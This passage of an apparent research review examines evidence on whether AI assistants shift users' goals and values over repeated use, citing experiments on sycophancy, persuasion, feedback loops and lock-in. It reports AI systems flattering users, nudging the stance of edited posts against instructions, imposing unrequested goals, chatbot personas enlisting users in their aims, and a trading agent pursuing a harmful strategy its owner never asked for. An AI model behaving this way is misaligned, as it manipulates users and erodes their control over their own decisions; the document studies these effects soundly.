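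By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. But every group used AI, so the study can't show how much of this came from using it.

A stronger test would vary the notes. When people tell an assistant that they might change jobs, researchers could have it store "is wondering whether to leave" for half of them and "is leaving" for the other half. If the second group had firmer plans three months later, the wording of the note would have caused the difference.

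### Asking, and giving the choice back

Daniel's assistant could have avoided most of the trouble by asking whether his mother's money and the football were fixed. If they were, he could save at most £230 a month and would need 20 months instead of 12 to reach £4,500. He could then decide whether to wait longer or aim for less.

Most people don't want an assistant that asks about every gap in a request. A sensible rule would be to ask only when different answers would lead to substantially different plans and the choice between them depends on the person's values. Otherwise, the assistant can state its assumption in a sentence and carry on.

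Many models have been poor at this. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025 on how well they support people's control over their own lives. A language model wrote 500 requests from imaginary users for each of six kinds of behaviour, and another model graded the responses by deducting points for faults. The scores are therefore average marks, not percentages of good responses.

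| Behaviour | What the imaginary user did | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Left out crucial information | 12.8% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | Asked the model to make a major life decision and promised to act on it | 38.7% |
| Not manipulating the user's values | Put an unusual value ahead of a conventional benefit such as money | 41.6% |

Twelve of the 20 models scored under 10% for asking clarifying questions. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.9%, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, even an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. When users asked for a decision, the typical response expressed hesitation but still recommended something.

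Anthropic's models were the best at leaving important decisions to users, scoring 60.7% on average compared with 21.2% for OpenAI's, but the worst at accepting users' unusual values, at 23.3%. One explanation for both results is that a model that questions people before they commit to something may do so whether they are asking it to choose for them or have already made an unusual choice. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

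Developers' published rules generally favour asking users what they want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as a tool that should maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and commits the company not to let its models be used to undermine human autonomy. To avoid pursuing the wrong objective, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. OpenAI has also said that its models should help users make their own best decisions.

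According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), since September 2025 an assistant that acts on a user's behalf should behave like a consultant working under an agreed contract, with the user agreeing, explicitly or implicitly, to its permitted actions, subgoals and costs. Allowing implicit agreement leaves room for the problem in Daniel's case, because he could be said to have agreed to the £4,500 by not objecting. The notes also record that OpenAI added a section in October 2025 discouraging language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, and that in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

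*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. Neither the rules nor the tests settle what an assistant should do when a person has thought about a decision and sincerely wants the assistant to make it. Refusing overrides the person's choice to let somebody else decide.

### The case for deferring

Deferring to a good adviser can be a way of living by one's values. A religious person who asks a priest about a moral question and follows the advice may be doing what matters most to them. Parents of a sick child let the specialist choose the treatment because they care more about the child's recovery than about making the choice. In Enoch's terms, these people give up some sovereignty over a decision without becoming alienated from what they care about. Someone who is exhausted or grieving may even stay truer to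 their values by letting a trusted person decide.

Sharma and colleagues accept much of this, since their definition of disempowerment doesn't include deference alone. Their example is a doctor, who has great power over a patient's treatment and over how the patient understands their own health. Whether that power harms the patient depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interests, which medical training and ethics exist partly to ensure.

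There is some evidence that AI is a competent adviser. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to the recommendations of standard economic models, although the AI was poor at adjusting spending after a change in income. In a study described in Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, people rated language models' answers to moral dilemmas as more trustworthy and reliable than those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the New York Times.

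But neither finding shows that the advice suits the recipient's values. A plan could be excellent by an economic model's standards and still cut the money Daniel sends to his mother. High ratings are weak evidence too, since people also rate flattery highly. The parents have good reasons to trust the specialist, who has a professional duty to the child and colleagues who can object. Most people who ask a chatbot what to do know much less about what its advice tends to favor, or why.

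Whether a decision handed to an AI reflects a person's values depends largely on whether the AI's answer would change if those values did. Researchers could test this by describing the same circumstances to an assistant many times, saying in some cases that the person cares most about security and in others that they care most about family. If the recommendations barely changed, the assistant would be applying its own priorities. The tests should also include requests that leave the priorities out, to see which ones the assistant supplies.

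If the teacher, in her eleventh week, tells the assistant how much weight she gives to time at home and to security, it only has to calculate the answer. If she just asks whether to leave, it has to choose the weights itself. At her original estimate of the business's chances, 40%, leaving becomes the better choice once time at home gets more than half the weight. So if the assistant tells her to leave without disputing that estimate, it has in effect decided that time at home should get more than half.

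## Whether the shifts last and add up

Suppose the teacher gives her evenings more than half the weight after reading the assistant's answer in the eleventh week. This shift could come from one tired evening and be gone by the weekend, or it could have built up through small pushes over the whole three months.

Most experiments measured people within minutes of a single conversation, so they can't show whether a shift lasts, whether repeated shifts accumulate, or whether many users move the same way. The answers could differ, since an effect might last for months without growing, and a sycophantic assistant could push every user a little further each week in the direction they already leaned while the average across users stayed the same.

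*Drift* here means repeated goal shifts that add up in one direction. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, use the word more broadly, for gradual and often unnoticed changes in how people think and act. They argue that long use of AI narrows the questions people ask and raises their confidence even when they have learned nothing new. They propose a framework for research and present no data.

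### What survives one conversation

These shifts often fade almost completely. The shift in value ratings that Rahman and colleagues found had nearly vanished by the next task, and the AI's effect on policy opinions had mostly worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues asked again months later. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes talking with a chatbot about either Republicans' views on environmental policy or cats and dogs. The first group felt warmer towards Republicans than the second straight afterwards, but a week later most of the difference had faded, leaving about 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move an average person up six places in a group of a hundred.

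Some effects last longer. In their small study, Teng and colleagues still found changed moral judgements after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, found that a guided conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that their views might be wrong, and that the effect was the same size 14 days later. Changes in attitudes to the other party may fade because the daily news pushes people back, whereas little in daily life discourages people from being humble. This is a guess, since the two experiments differed in many other ways.

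*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports the longest-lasting effect on behaviour, from a hospital experiment that gave patients access to a chatbot around a doctor's visit. The link stopped working after the visit, and the doctors didn't change how they treated other patients. Yet three to six months later, the patients who had used the chatbot still differed from the others in the diagnostic tests they received. The researchers suggest that a single use may have changed what patients ask their doctors for, or that patients kept consulting other AI tools on their own. In the second case, the AI influence would have continued after the experiment.

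A gap between people who used an assistant and people who didn't can also close because the second group changes. Suppose that 30% of teachers who used an assistant plan to leave, against 20% of those who didn't, and that after a hard spring the figures are 30% and 28%. The effect seems to have faded, but every teacher who used the assistant may want the same thing as before. In that case, the assistant brought forward a decision that many would have reached anyway. For this reason, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, argue that researchers should compare whole histories of use at several later dates, rather than compare people with their own starting point. They found that part of the change over time in an earlier experiment on correcting misconceptions about psychology may have come from the comparison group.

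### How repeated pushes could accumulate

Whether small pushes add up depends on how much of each one is left when the next arrives. If every conversation adds *d*, and a share *r* of any earlier change survives until the next conversation, the total after *n* conversations is

total = *d* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

Suppose each weekly conversation adds 0.02 to the weight the teacher gives to time at home, which starts at 0.40. If half of the accumulated change lasts from one week to the next, the weight reaches 0.44 after 12 conversations, and more conversations would not raise it further. If 95% lasts, the weight reaches 0.58, which is high enough that leaving becomes the better choice. An experiment with one conversation would find an effect of 0.02 in both cases.

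In the political persuasion experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. With one conversation a month, the total effect would level off at about 1.7 times that of a single conversation. But this estimate assumes that every conversation has an equally strong effect. People may become harder to move once they have heard the arguments, or easier to move as they come to trust the assistant, so researchers have to measure repeated use directly.

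### Where the idea of a feedback loop comes from

The most influential experiments on repeated exposure measured judgements about faces and moving dots rather than goals. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), 50 people first saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias.

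The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were unreliable. When a network can't predict individual answers well, it can score better by guessing the more common one. In an extreme test, the researchers used answers that were random except for the same slight tilt toward "more sad", and the network called every group of faces sad.

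A new set of 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces, seeing the network's answer after giving their own.

| | Share of groups people called "more sad" |
|---|---|
| Before seeing any of the network's answers | 49.9% |
| First 50 judgements with the network | 50.7% |
| Last 50 judgements with the network | 61.4% |

These figures include only people's own first answers to each group of faces, so people had learned the bias rather than simply copying. The bias grew with exposure. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such growth. Part of the difference came from the label, because people learned less from the network when the researchers told them it was a person.

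In a task with moving dots, repeated exposure to an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates steadily more accurate, while a biased one made them steadily more biased. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but people noticed the accurate one's influence more.

Calling this a "loop" slightly overstates what the experiments showed. Nobody retrained the network on the answers of the people it had biased, so the influence passed only once from people to a network to other people. This also all happened in one sitting, and Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to learn whether the bias lasts.

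In an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who used a biased AI assistant for a simulated medical diagnosis kept making its mistakes after they stopped working with it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe another study in which a biased AI had a similar effect on medical trainees' later unaided decisions, along with slightly better accuracy on cases where the AI had been right. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, found in four experiments with 782 people that AI recommendations that matched gender stereotypes strengthened them, while recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed people's bias.

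In all of these tasks, people judge something outside themselves, and there is often a right answer. Nobody has shown that people pick up an AI's priorities the way they pick up its errors in judging sad faces.

### Three weeks and five days of advice

In one of two studies of personal advice that measured people repeatedly, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed relationships, careers or habits with it every other day for three weeks. People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the sycophantic chatbot than among those with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and then held steady. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only feeling understood by the chatbot kept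 rising. People's certainty in their own views stayed flat or fell slightly.

This looks more like a one-time shift than a gradual increase. The sycophantic group also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life conversations (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people as before.

Akbulut and colleagues found steadier growth in their five-day study of personalised chatbots. People came to feel closer to the chatbot, and their willingness to take its advice rose by about 0.08 points with each session, whether or not it knew anything about them. Afterwards, they also thought it more acceptable to share intimate information with a chatbot or look to one for friendship. People became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice if their chatbot either had no personal information or remembered earlier conversations, but not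 if it used a profile from a questionnaire.

Some of this growth could come from people getting used to the questions, or from the daily topics, which moved from ideal relationships to subjects such as personal boundaries. Both studies measured people's attitudes to advisers but not their goals. Those attitudes could affect where people later get their goals.

### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

The longest controlled evidence comes from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers worked with OpenAI, which provided the conversation data, and randomly assigned people to discuss set personal topics, set non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, people said separately whether they would choose an AI and whether they would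 choose a human to talk to about personal issues, and many chose both.

| Daily conversations | Would choose AI: day 1 | Would choose AI: day 28 | Would choose a human: day 1 | Would choose a human: day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Everyone used ChatGPT, so the group with non-personal topics is the baseline. Its figures barely changed, so daily use alone doesn't explain the shift in the other two groups. Both groups moved reliably further towards AI than the baseline did, but only the group with personal topics moved reliably further away from humans.

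The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because the researchers excluded those who skipped too many days or surveys. People who disliked confiding in ChatGPT were probably more likely to give up, and losing them would make the shift towards AI look larger than it was. The trial also ended on day 28, so how long the new preference lasted is unknown.

Measuring people only at the start and end can't show whether the preference built up gradually. In two shorter experiments by the same team, people talked for five minutes about an emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger. After this single conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to the stranger. These figures aren't directly comparable with the trial's, because choosing between an AI and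 a stranger is different from choosing between an AI and a sister, but they suggest that much of a month's change could happen on the first day.

The trial measured people's stated preference about whom to confide in, which is neither an objective nor a value. Shi and colleagues didn't record whom people turned to. The preference still matters for the teacher, because if she comes to prefer the assistant to her sister, she loses one of the people who might have disagreed with the assistant.

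### Career plans after four days of reflection

One trial did measure people's goals. Soh and colleagues randomly assigned young adults to reflect on their careers for four days, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering nearly identical questions on a form. In the larger of its two studies, 224 people completed the programme. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) reports that those with the chatbot finished slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than those with the form, with standardised coefficients between 0.04 and 0.08.

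By contrast, people seemed to become more certain during the conversations. On a five-point scale, how sure they sounded rose from 4.11 in their first message of a session to 4.32 in their last. People can sound decided at the end of a conversation without being any more committed to the plan a few days later, which is a reason not to treat transcripts as evidence of lasting change.

The researchers then looked for features of the conversations that predicted how people fared. None of 48 tests found a link between a day's conversation and that evening's survey. Of 32 tests covering the whole programme, one held up: the more often the chatbot pressed someone to decide, the more doubtful they were at the end. This could be because pressure causes doubt, but the chatbot also asked again whenever people hesitated, so hesitant people got more pressure. None of the features predicted people's answers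 to the survey a month later.

The chatbot had instructions not to validate everything people said, yet it praised or reassured them in about half of its turns, and in nearly three quarters for some people. The people it praised most did no better or worse than the others once the researchers accounted for how doubtful they had been at the start. This is somewhat reassuring about flattery, but the chatbot was praising people for reflecting on their own plans, and the researchers couldn't judge whether it endorsed bad plans.

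The null results call for caution because most of the final tests included only 107 people. A sample that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of roughly 0.27 but will usually miss much weaker ones, and the trial's own effects were much smaller than 0.27. Only 89 people remained for the survey a month later.

### People who took up a chatbot's cause

Stories from outside the laboratory seem to show much larger changes. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to get the older model back, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Some people kept campaigning for months. The campaign was a real goal for them, since it took time they could have spent on something else.

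Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts about the change and found that some users relied on GPT-4o for their work and others were attached to it as a companion. Because the posts come from people who chose to speak up, they can't show how common the attachment was. They also don't show that the model steered anyone. People can campaign for the return of a product that had no means of persuading them, as they did for the original Coca-Cola in 1985. Wanting to keep something one likes is an ordinary goal, even if the model's flattery was part of why users liked it.

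Some users seem to promote the aims of a chatbot persona, a character with a name and a mission that emerges over long conversations. Adele Lopez collected many such cases in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 LessWrong post, mostly by reading public Reddit accounts. Users posted manifestos in the persona's voice, argued for AI rights, and shared prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots.

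If these accounts are what they seem, they are the clearest examples of people working for goals that came from an AI system. But Lopez looked for people who were already behaving this way, so the collection can't be used to estimate the risk to an ordinary user. It is also hard to tell from a post whether its author believes it, is playing a role or has pasted in the chatbot's text. Many of the users were already interested in mysticism, and some might have joined another movement without a chatbot. The cases are a good reason to run studies that follow people from before they start using a chatbot, but they can't replace those studies.

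### Moving the same way without becoming alike

Critics of AI often worry about *homogenization*, people becoming more alike. This is separate from whether people all move in one direction. Suppose three teachers give time at home weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. An assistant that adds 0.1 to each weight moves all three teachers the same way but leaves them as different as before. An assistant that pulls the weights towards the middle, to 0.35, 0.4 and 0.45, makes the teachers more alike but keeps the average weight at 0.4.

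In the 28-day trial, the share of people in the group with personal topics who would choose an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. This brought the group closer to an even split, so the chance that two people picked at random would give the same answer fell from about 57% to 51%. If the share rose past 50%, people would start to agree more again, and above about 68% they would be more alike than at the start.

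Most evidence of homogenization concerns what people produce. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who got story ideas from an AI wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that resembled one another more. People can write similar stories or business plans while wanting different things. Their goals can also become more alike while their actions differ. Two teachers with the same assistant could both come to care more about independence, and one could open a tutoring business while the other moved to a sheep farm.

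To detect a common direction, researchers need the average change in what people want, because a whole population can move together without its members becoming more alike. Averages can't show whether people are becoming alike, so detecting homogenization requires the spread of people's answers before and after they use the assistant, compared with the spread in a group that doesn't use it.

### A trial that could answer all three questions

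A long randomised trial with different amounts of use, ending with a period without the assistant, could test whether the shifts last and add up. Researchers could recruit people who are considering a change in their lives and measure their objectives and values several times before the trial, to learn how much their answers vary without any intervention. They would then randomly assign them to no assistant, a human adviser, or one of two assistants from different companies. People in the assistant groups would have one, twelve or a hundred conversations over six months.

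Comparing these amounts on the same date would show whether the pushes add up. Taking the assistant away and measuring everyone after one, three and six months would show which changes last. Comparing the direction and spread of individual changes between the two assistants would show whether users change in similar ways and whether that depends on which assistant they use.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a trial in which people gave up AI, which shows that such trials are feasible. Two weeks after it ended, 442 people answered a survey. The group that had given up AI was still less lonely, but it was also still using AI less. The benefit could therefore have come from continued lower use, so a long trial would have to record what people use after it ends. Differences in people's sense of competence and autonomy appeared only in the later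 survey, which is a good reason to measure more than once.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues point out that people who use AI also influence those who don't, through everyday conversation and advice. If the teacher's assistant makes her keen on tutoring and she tells a colleague about it over lunch, his plans may change too. If he is in the trial's group without an assistant, the two groups will look more similar than they should. Assigning whole schools instead of individual teachers would mostly solve this, but the trial would need many more people.

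## Whether joint goals drift toward the model's tendencies

A long trial with two assistants could show directly whether people come to want what their assistant's output leans toward. Until somebody runs one, the case for this kind of drift rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Models bring tendencies of their own into conversation, beyond whatever they pick up from the user.
2. Those tendencies reach people's goals as well as their opinions.
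3. The shifts last and add up.
4. Nothing else in the person's life pulls back hard enough to cancel them.

If all of this is true, a person and an AI system working together will gradually come to pursue the goals the model tends toward. Each premise can be true to a greater or lesser degree, so people might drift only part of the way.

### The values that models express

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied the values Claude expresses in real use. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's reply depended more on judgement than on facts. A Claude model then listed the values in each reply. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't suit them, a suggestion to reshape the role counted as "personal agency", while a suggestion to use the mismatch to learn new skills counted as "professional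 growth".

"Values in the Wild" lists 3,307 values that Claude expressed in conversations, but five of them made up nearly a quarter of all occurrences: helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. These describe how an assistant does its job and are unlikely to change a person's goals. The values that could affect someone's life were rarer and depended on the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately often when people asked for relationship advice. Someone who hears about boundaries whenever they mention a difficult parent might start to see the whole relationship in terms of boundaries.

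Claude also supported its users' values much more often than it opposed them. It did so in 43% of the conversations, offered a different perspective in 7% and resisted in 5%. In the rest, it stayed neutral or there were no values to respond to. In a fifth of the supportive exchanges where the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. Huang and colleagues did not record who raised a value first, and the Claude model that labeled the conversations may overcount helpfulness in Claude's replies.

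Other researchers have models choose between pairs of outcomes and check whether the choices fit a single ranking. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mazeika and colleagues did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes. The choices were fairly consistent, more so in larger models, and models from different companies had similar rankings. The argument for drift depends on this kind of stable tendency, shared by many models.

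But Trhlik and colleagues suspected that the consistency depended on asking every question in the same setting. They collected 1.2 million choices from five models, asking each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad ranking of kinds of outcome stayed the same across settings, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a factor of about 2.5 in the median case. When comparing countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture, all five models leaned further towards richer countries when they had no writing task, and further towards poorer ones when they were writing a video script.

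*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites further studies in which the values models state differ from those their choices imply. A model therefore seems unlikely to lean the same way in every task. If it leans one way in some tasks and the opposite way in others, the effects on a person who uses it for everything might cancel out. But if it leans the same way whenever people ask about their partners, the effects would not cancel out across the millions of people who ask.

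Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether AI models shift the stance of people's writing even when told to preserve its voice and meaning. They had nine models improve social media posts on subjects such as abortion and feminism, and scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after editing. One of Google's open models moved posts in the "in favour" direction on every topic except atheism, and models from other companies showed similar patterns. How favourably a model spoke about a topic predicted the direction of its edits only moderately well (a correlation of 0.41). On atheism, the models spoke favourably but tended to edit posts the other way. The study did not measure whether any writer's opinion changed.

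### Asked alone and asked for advice

The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues provides the best evidence against the idea that models bring their own tendencies into conversation. When asked directly how to split the £97, the model gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. When it advised people, it suggested donating about £37 on average, much the same as the human advisers did. The model also gave everything away when prompted to act as an adviser, so the change seems to have come from talking to a person rather than from the role.

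Maier and colleagues explain that the human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same population, whereas the model came to resemble them by accommodating their views. In an automated analysis, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed the person's plan, compared with 47% of the human advisers. If models always accommodate users' views, testing a model without users reveals little about what it will tell them, and the model can't lead them in a direction of its own.

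However, participants in this experiment stated a preferred donation before the conversation, so the model could accommodate it. People often don't state a preference first. Daniel asked for help to "sort out" his finances without saying how large a reserve he wanted, so the assistant had to get the figure from somewhere else. The three models that Rahman and colleagues tested moved people's value ratings in the same direction, even when instructed not to recommend anything.

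A model's tendencies may have the most influence when the user has said little about what they want. Researchers could test this by giving an assistant the same decision many times and varying only how much the user reveals about their preferences. If this is right, the recommendations should move steadily from the model's own choice towards the user's as the user reveals more.

### From a model's leaning to a person's goal

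The experiments on framing and persuasion leave open whether a model's leaning would reach people's objectives or values.

People's ratings of their values, at least, can change. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which researchers tried to change people's value priorities, for example by asking them to analyse their reasons for holding a value. The effects were small to medium, and those of one 30-minute session were still detectable four weeks later. But these experiments targeted people's values directly, unlike an ordinary conversation about a job.

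Rahman and colleagues also cite two findings in which people moved toward a characteristic of the AI itself. In one, people's descriptions of their own personality shifted toward a chatbot's traits. In the other, people's confidence in their decisions came to match the confidence an AI adviser expressed, and still matched it when they later decided without the adviser. Neither finding is about goals, but both involve the kind of shift toward the model that the argument requires.

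People's goals are probably harder to change than their opinions when they have already settled on those goals, because a new goal has to displace an old one. This objection is weaker when a person has a vague wish and the assistant turns it into a plan. Daniel, for example, had no earlier savings target to abandon when he acquired the £4,500 one.

The career trial with a chatbot did measure goals, and people who used the chatbot ended up slightly less committed to their plans than those who filled in a form. This shift was not toward any career the model was known to favour. So far, the evidence that models' leanings influence people's goals consists mainly of plausible explanations of how they could.

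### Whether the shifts accumulate, and where they lead

Most of the shifts that researchers have followed up faded, and the trials with repeated use mainly found changes in attitudes to the chatbot.

A shift in what someone wants can also have consequences that outlast it. Sharma and colleagues argue that when people act on distorted beliefs or on values that aren't really theirs, they end up in situations that reflect the distortion. Suppose Daniel stops going to football with his brother for a year to follow the plan. If his enthusiasm for saving fades the following spring, his brother may have found somebody else to go with.

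Shifts can also build up when models learn from people whom earlier models have influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version with one AI and many people who are all estimating the same quantity. Each person has some private evidence and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat this report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice and become more confident. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the process repeats.

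Whether the process runs away depends on how much the AI and the people trust each other. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, *λ*₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's report, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own belief. The group becomes permanently certain of a wrong answer if

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

With 100 people, the two weights need only be slightly above 0.1 to cross the threshold. Below it, everyone eventually finds the right answer. Qiu and colleagues add that enormous groups don't automatically cross the threshold, because people give less weight to each opinion as the group grows.

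Researchers have also looked for signs of this drift in real conversations with OpenAI's models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, although in other cases it increased over time. A new version may also attract different users or tasks, which could change the variety too. The data cover what people typed about, not what they believed or wanted.

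The formal result complicates the argument about drift. The AI in the result has no leaning of its own, yet the group becomes certain of something that grew out of its members' early guesses. Repeated influence can therefore build up and become permanent without moving people toward any tendency the model started with.

### What pulls the other way

Relatives, employers, bank balances and boredom constantly put pressure on most people's goals, and an assistant's influence has to compete with all of them. For example, Daniel's mother will phone if her money doesn't arrive.

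Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this objection at the level of whole societies. Jedlička argues that a group of forecasts in which people gradually lose influence to AI include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out feedback that would slow it, such as public opposition, organised movements and political conflict. People also show *reactance*, a tendency to resist when they feel someone is restricting their freedom. Jedlička borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The evidence is mostly historical, and Jedlička presents the comparisons as a guide to what could happen rather than a prediction.

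This kind of resistance depends on people noticing the influence, and users of biased autocomplete mostly denied that it had influenced them. Using an assistant can also weaken the competing influence of other people, since people who discussed personal topics with ChatGPT for 28 days became less inclined to confide in a human.

Much of this corrective pull, however, doesn't depend on anyone noticing the AI's influence. Daniel's mother can ask where her money is without knowing that a chatbot influenced him. Her phone call works because the change affects her and she finds out about it within a month. This kind of correction is probably strong when a new goal soon hurts someone who will complain, and weak when the change is slow and private. For example, nobody would phone the teacher because she had started to imagine a business with four employees instead of one run from her kitchen table.

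### A numerical illustration

A small model shows how these forces combine. The numbers are invented, and the model is meant only as an illustration. Let *g* be the weight Daniel gives to saving, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the remainder going to his family. The rest of his life pulls him toward *h* = 0.3. The assistant tends toward *M* = 0.7, but it also mirrors him to a degree *s*, where 0 means not at all and 1 means completely. Its advice is therefore a mixture of its own tendency and his current view:

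advice = (1 − *s*)*M* + *sg*

After each conversation, Daniel moves a fraction *a* of the way toward the advice and a fraction *b* of the way toward *h*:

new *g* = *g* + *a*(advice − *g*) + *b*(*h* − *g*)

He stops moving when the two pulls balance, which happens at

*g* = [*a*(1 − *s*)*M* + *bh*] / [*a*(1 − *s*) + *b*]

| Situation (with *a* = 0.05) | Where Daniel settles |
|---|---|
| No mirroring, *b* = 0.05 | 0.50 |
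| Strong mirroring (*s* = 0.8), *b* = 0.05 | 0.37 |
| No pull from the rest of his life (*b* = 0), any *s* below 1 | 0.70 |
| The assistant exaggerates his own leaning, *b* = 0.05 | 0.10 |

When the two pulls are equally strong and the assistant doesn't mirror him, Daniel ends up halfway between *h* and *M*. With strong mirroring, he ends up only a sixth of the way from *h* to *M*. The donation experiment gives a rough idea of how strong mirroring can be. People without advice gave £30.40 on average, the model's own choice was £97, and its suggestions averaged £36.70. These figures correspond to an *s* of about 0.9, at which Daniel would settle at 0.34, barely above where he started.

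If nothing in his life pulls him back, he ends up at 0.7 however much the assistant mirrors him, unless the mirroring is complete. Mirroring only slows him down. He covers half the distance in 14 conversations with no mirroring and in 69 with *s* = 0.8.

The outcome depends on the ratio between the assistant's pull and the pull of everything else. If both were ten times weaker, Daniel would take longer to settle but would end up in the same place. An experiment with one conversation measures the assistant's pull but not what opposes it, so a very small effect doesn't prove safety, and a large one doesn't prove danger.

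In the last row, the assistant has no fixed tendency. It offers *g* + 0.5(*g* − 0.5), which exaggerates whichever side of the midpoint Daniel is on. He starts out caring more about his family than about saving, and he settles at 0.1, further from 0.7 than when he began. Somebody whose life pulls toward 0.6 would settle at 0.7 with the same assistant. If researchers studied only that person, they might conclude that the assistant favours saving. To tell exaggeration from a fixed tendency, they need to study people who start on both sides of the midpoint.

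The calculation assumes that the rest of Daniel's life is independent of the assistant, which may not be true if his friends and relatives use it too. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this problem by adapting the *Friedkin–Johnsen model*, a standard sociological model in which people keep part of their original opinion and take the rest from those around them. In their version, an AI edits the messages people send one another, moving the opinion in each message toward a fixed position that the AI treats as neutral. They compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone in the network. A small bias in each message can shift average opinion by much more, because people absorb the bias, write from their new position, and have the AI edit their messages again.

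The same thing can happen to Daniel. Suppose half of the pull from the rest of his life comes from people who use the same assistant and drift as he does. He would then settle at 0.41 instead of 0.37 with strong mirroring, and at 0.57 instead of 0.50 with no mirroring, because the people who might have held him back would be drifting too.

Tomašev and colleagues use similar mathematics but reach a different result, because the assistant in their model pulls users toward an outdated picture of their own values. In their simulations, people kept up with changing circumstances only if the assistant's influence stayed below a limit that depended on how quickly they learned from experience. For Daniel, this suggests that how fast people learn from consequences matters as much as how persuasive the assistant is.

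### Drift in conduct

Daniel's behaviour could drift without any change in what he wants. Suppose he still gives saving a weight of 0.3, but leaves half of his spending decisions to an assistant that makes them as if the weight were 0.7. His spending as a whole then reflects a weight of 0.5 from the first month. This kind of drift can happen whenever a person delegates to a model with a tendency, even if the model doesn't persuade them of anything and no effect lasts or builds up.

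*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical paper, gives the example of an investor whose AI trading agent was fine-tuned on three years of her transactions. The agent usually trades as she would, but when markets tighten, it begins to profit from thinly traded securities in ways that disadvantage less-informed investors. She sees good returns on her dashboard and doesn't override any trades. She never asked for this strategy, and her own values may not have changed.

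The paper predicts that she will be slow to intervene because the trades feel like her own. When an agent has matched her intentions for a long time, its actions seem familiar, so she sees a harmful trade as a sign of skill rather than something to stop. This differs from the usual worry about delegation, that people feel distant from what a machine does for them. The paper presents no data, but one of its testable predictions is that harmful strategies will continue for a while before users begin to override them.

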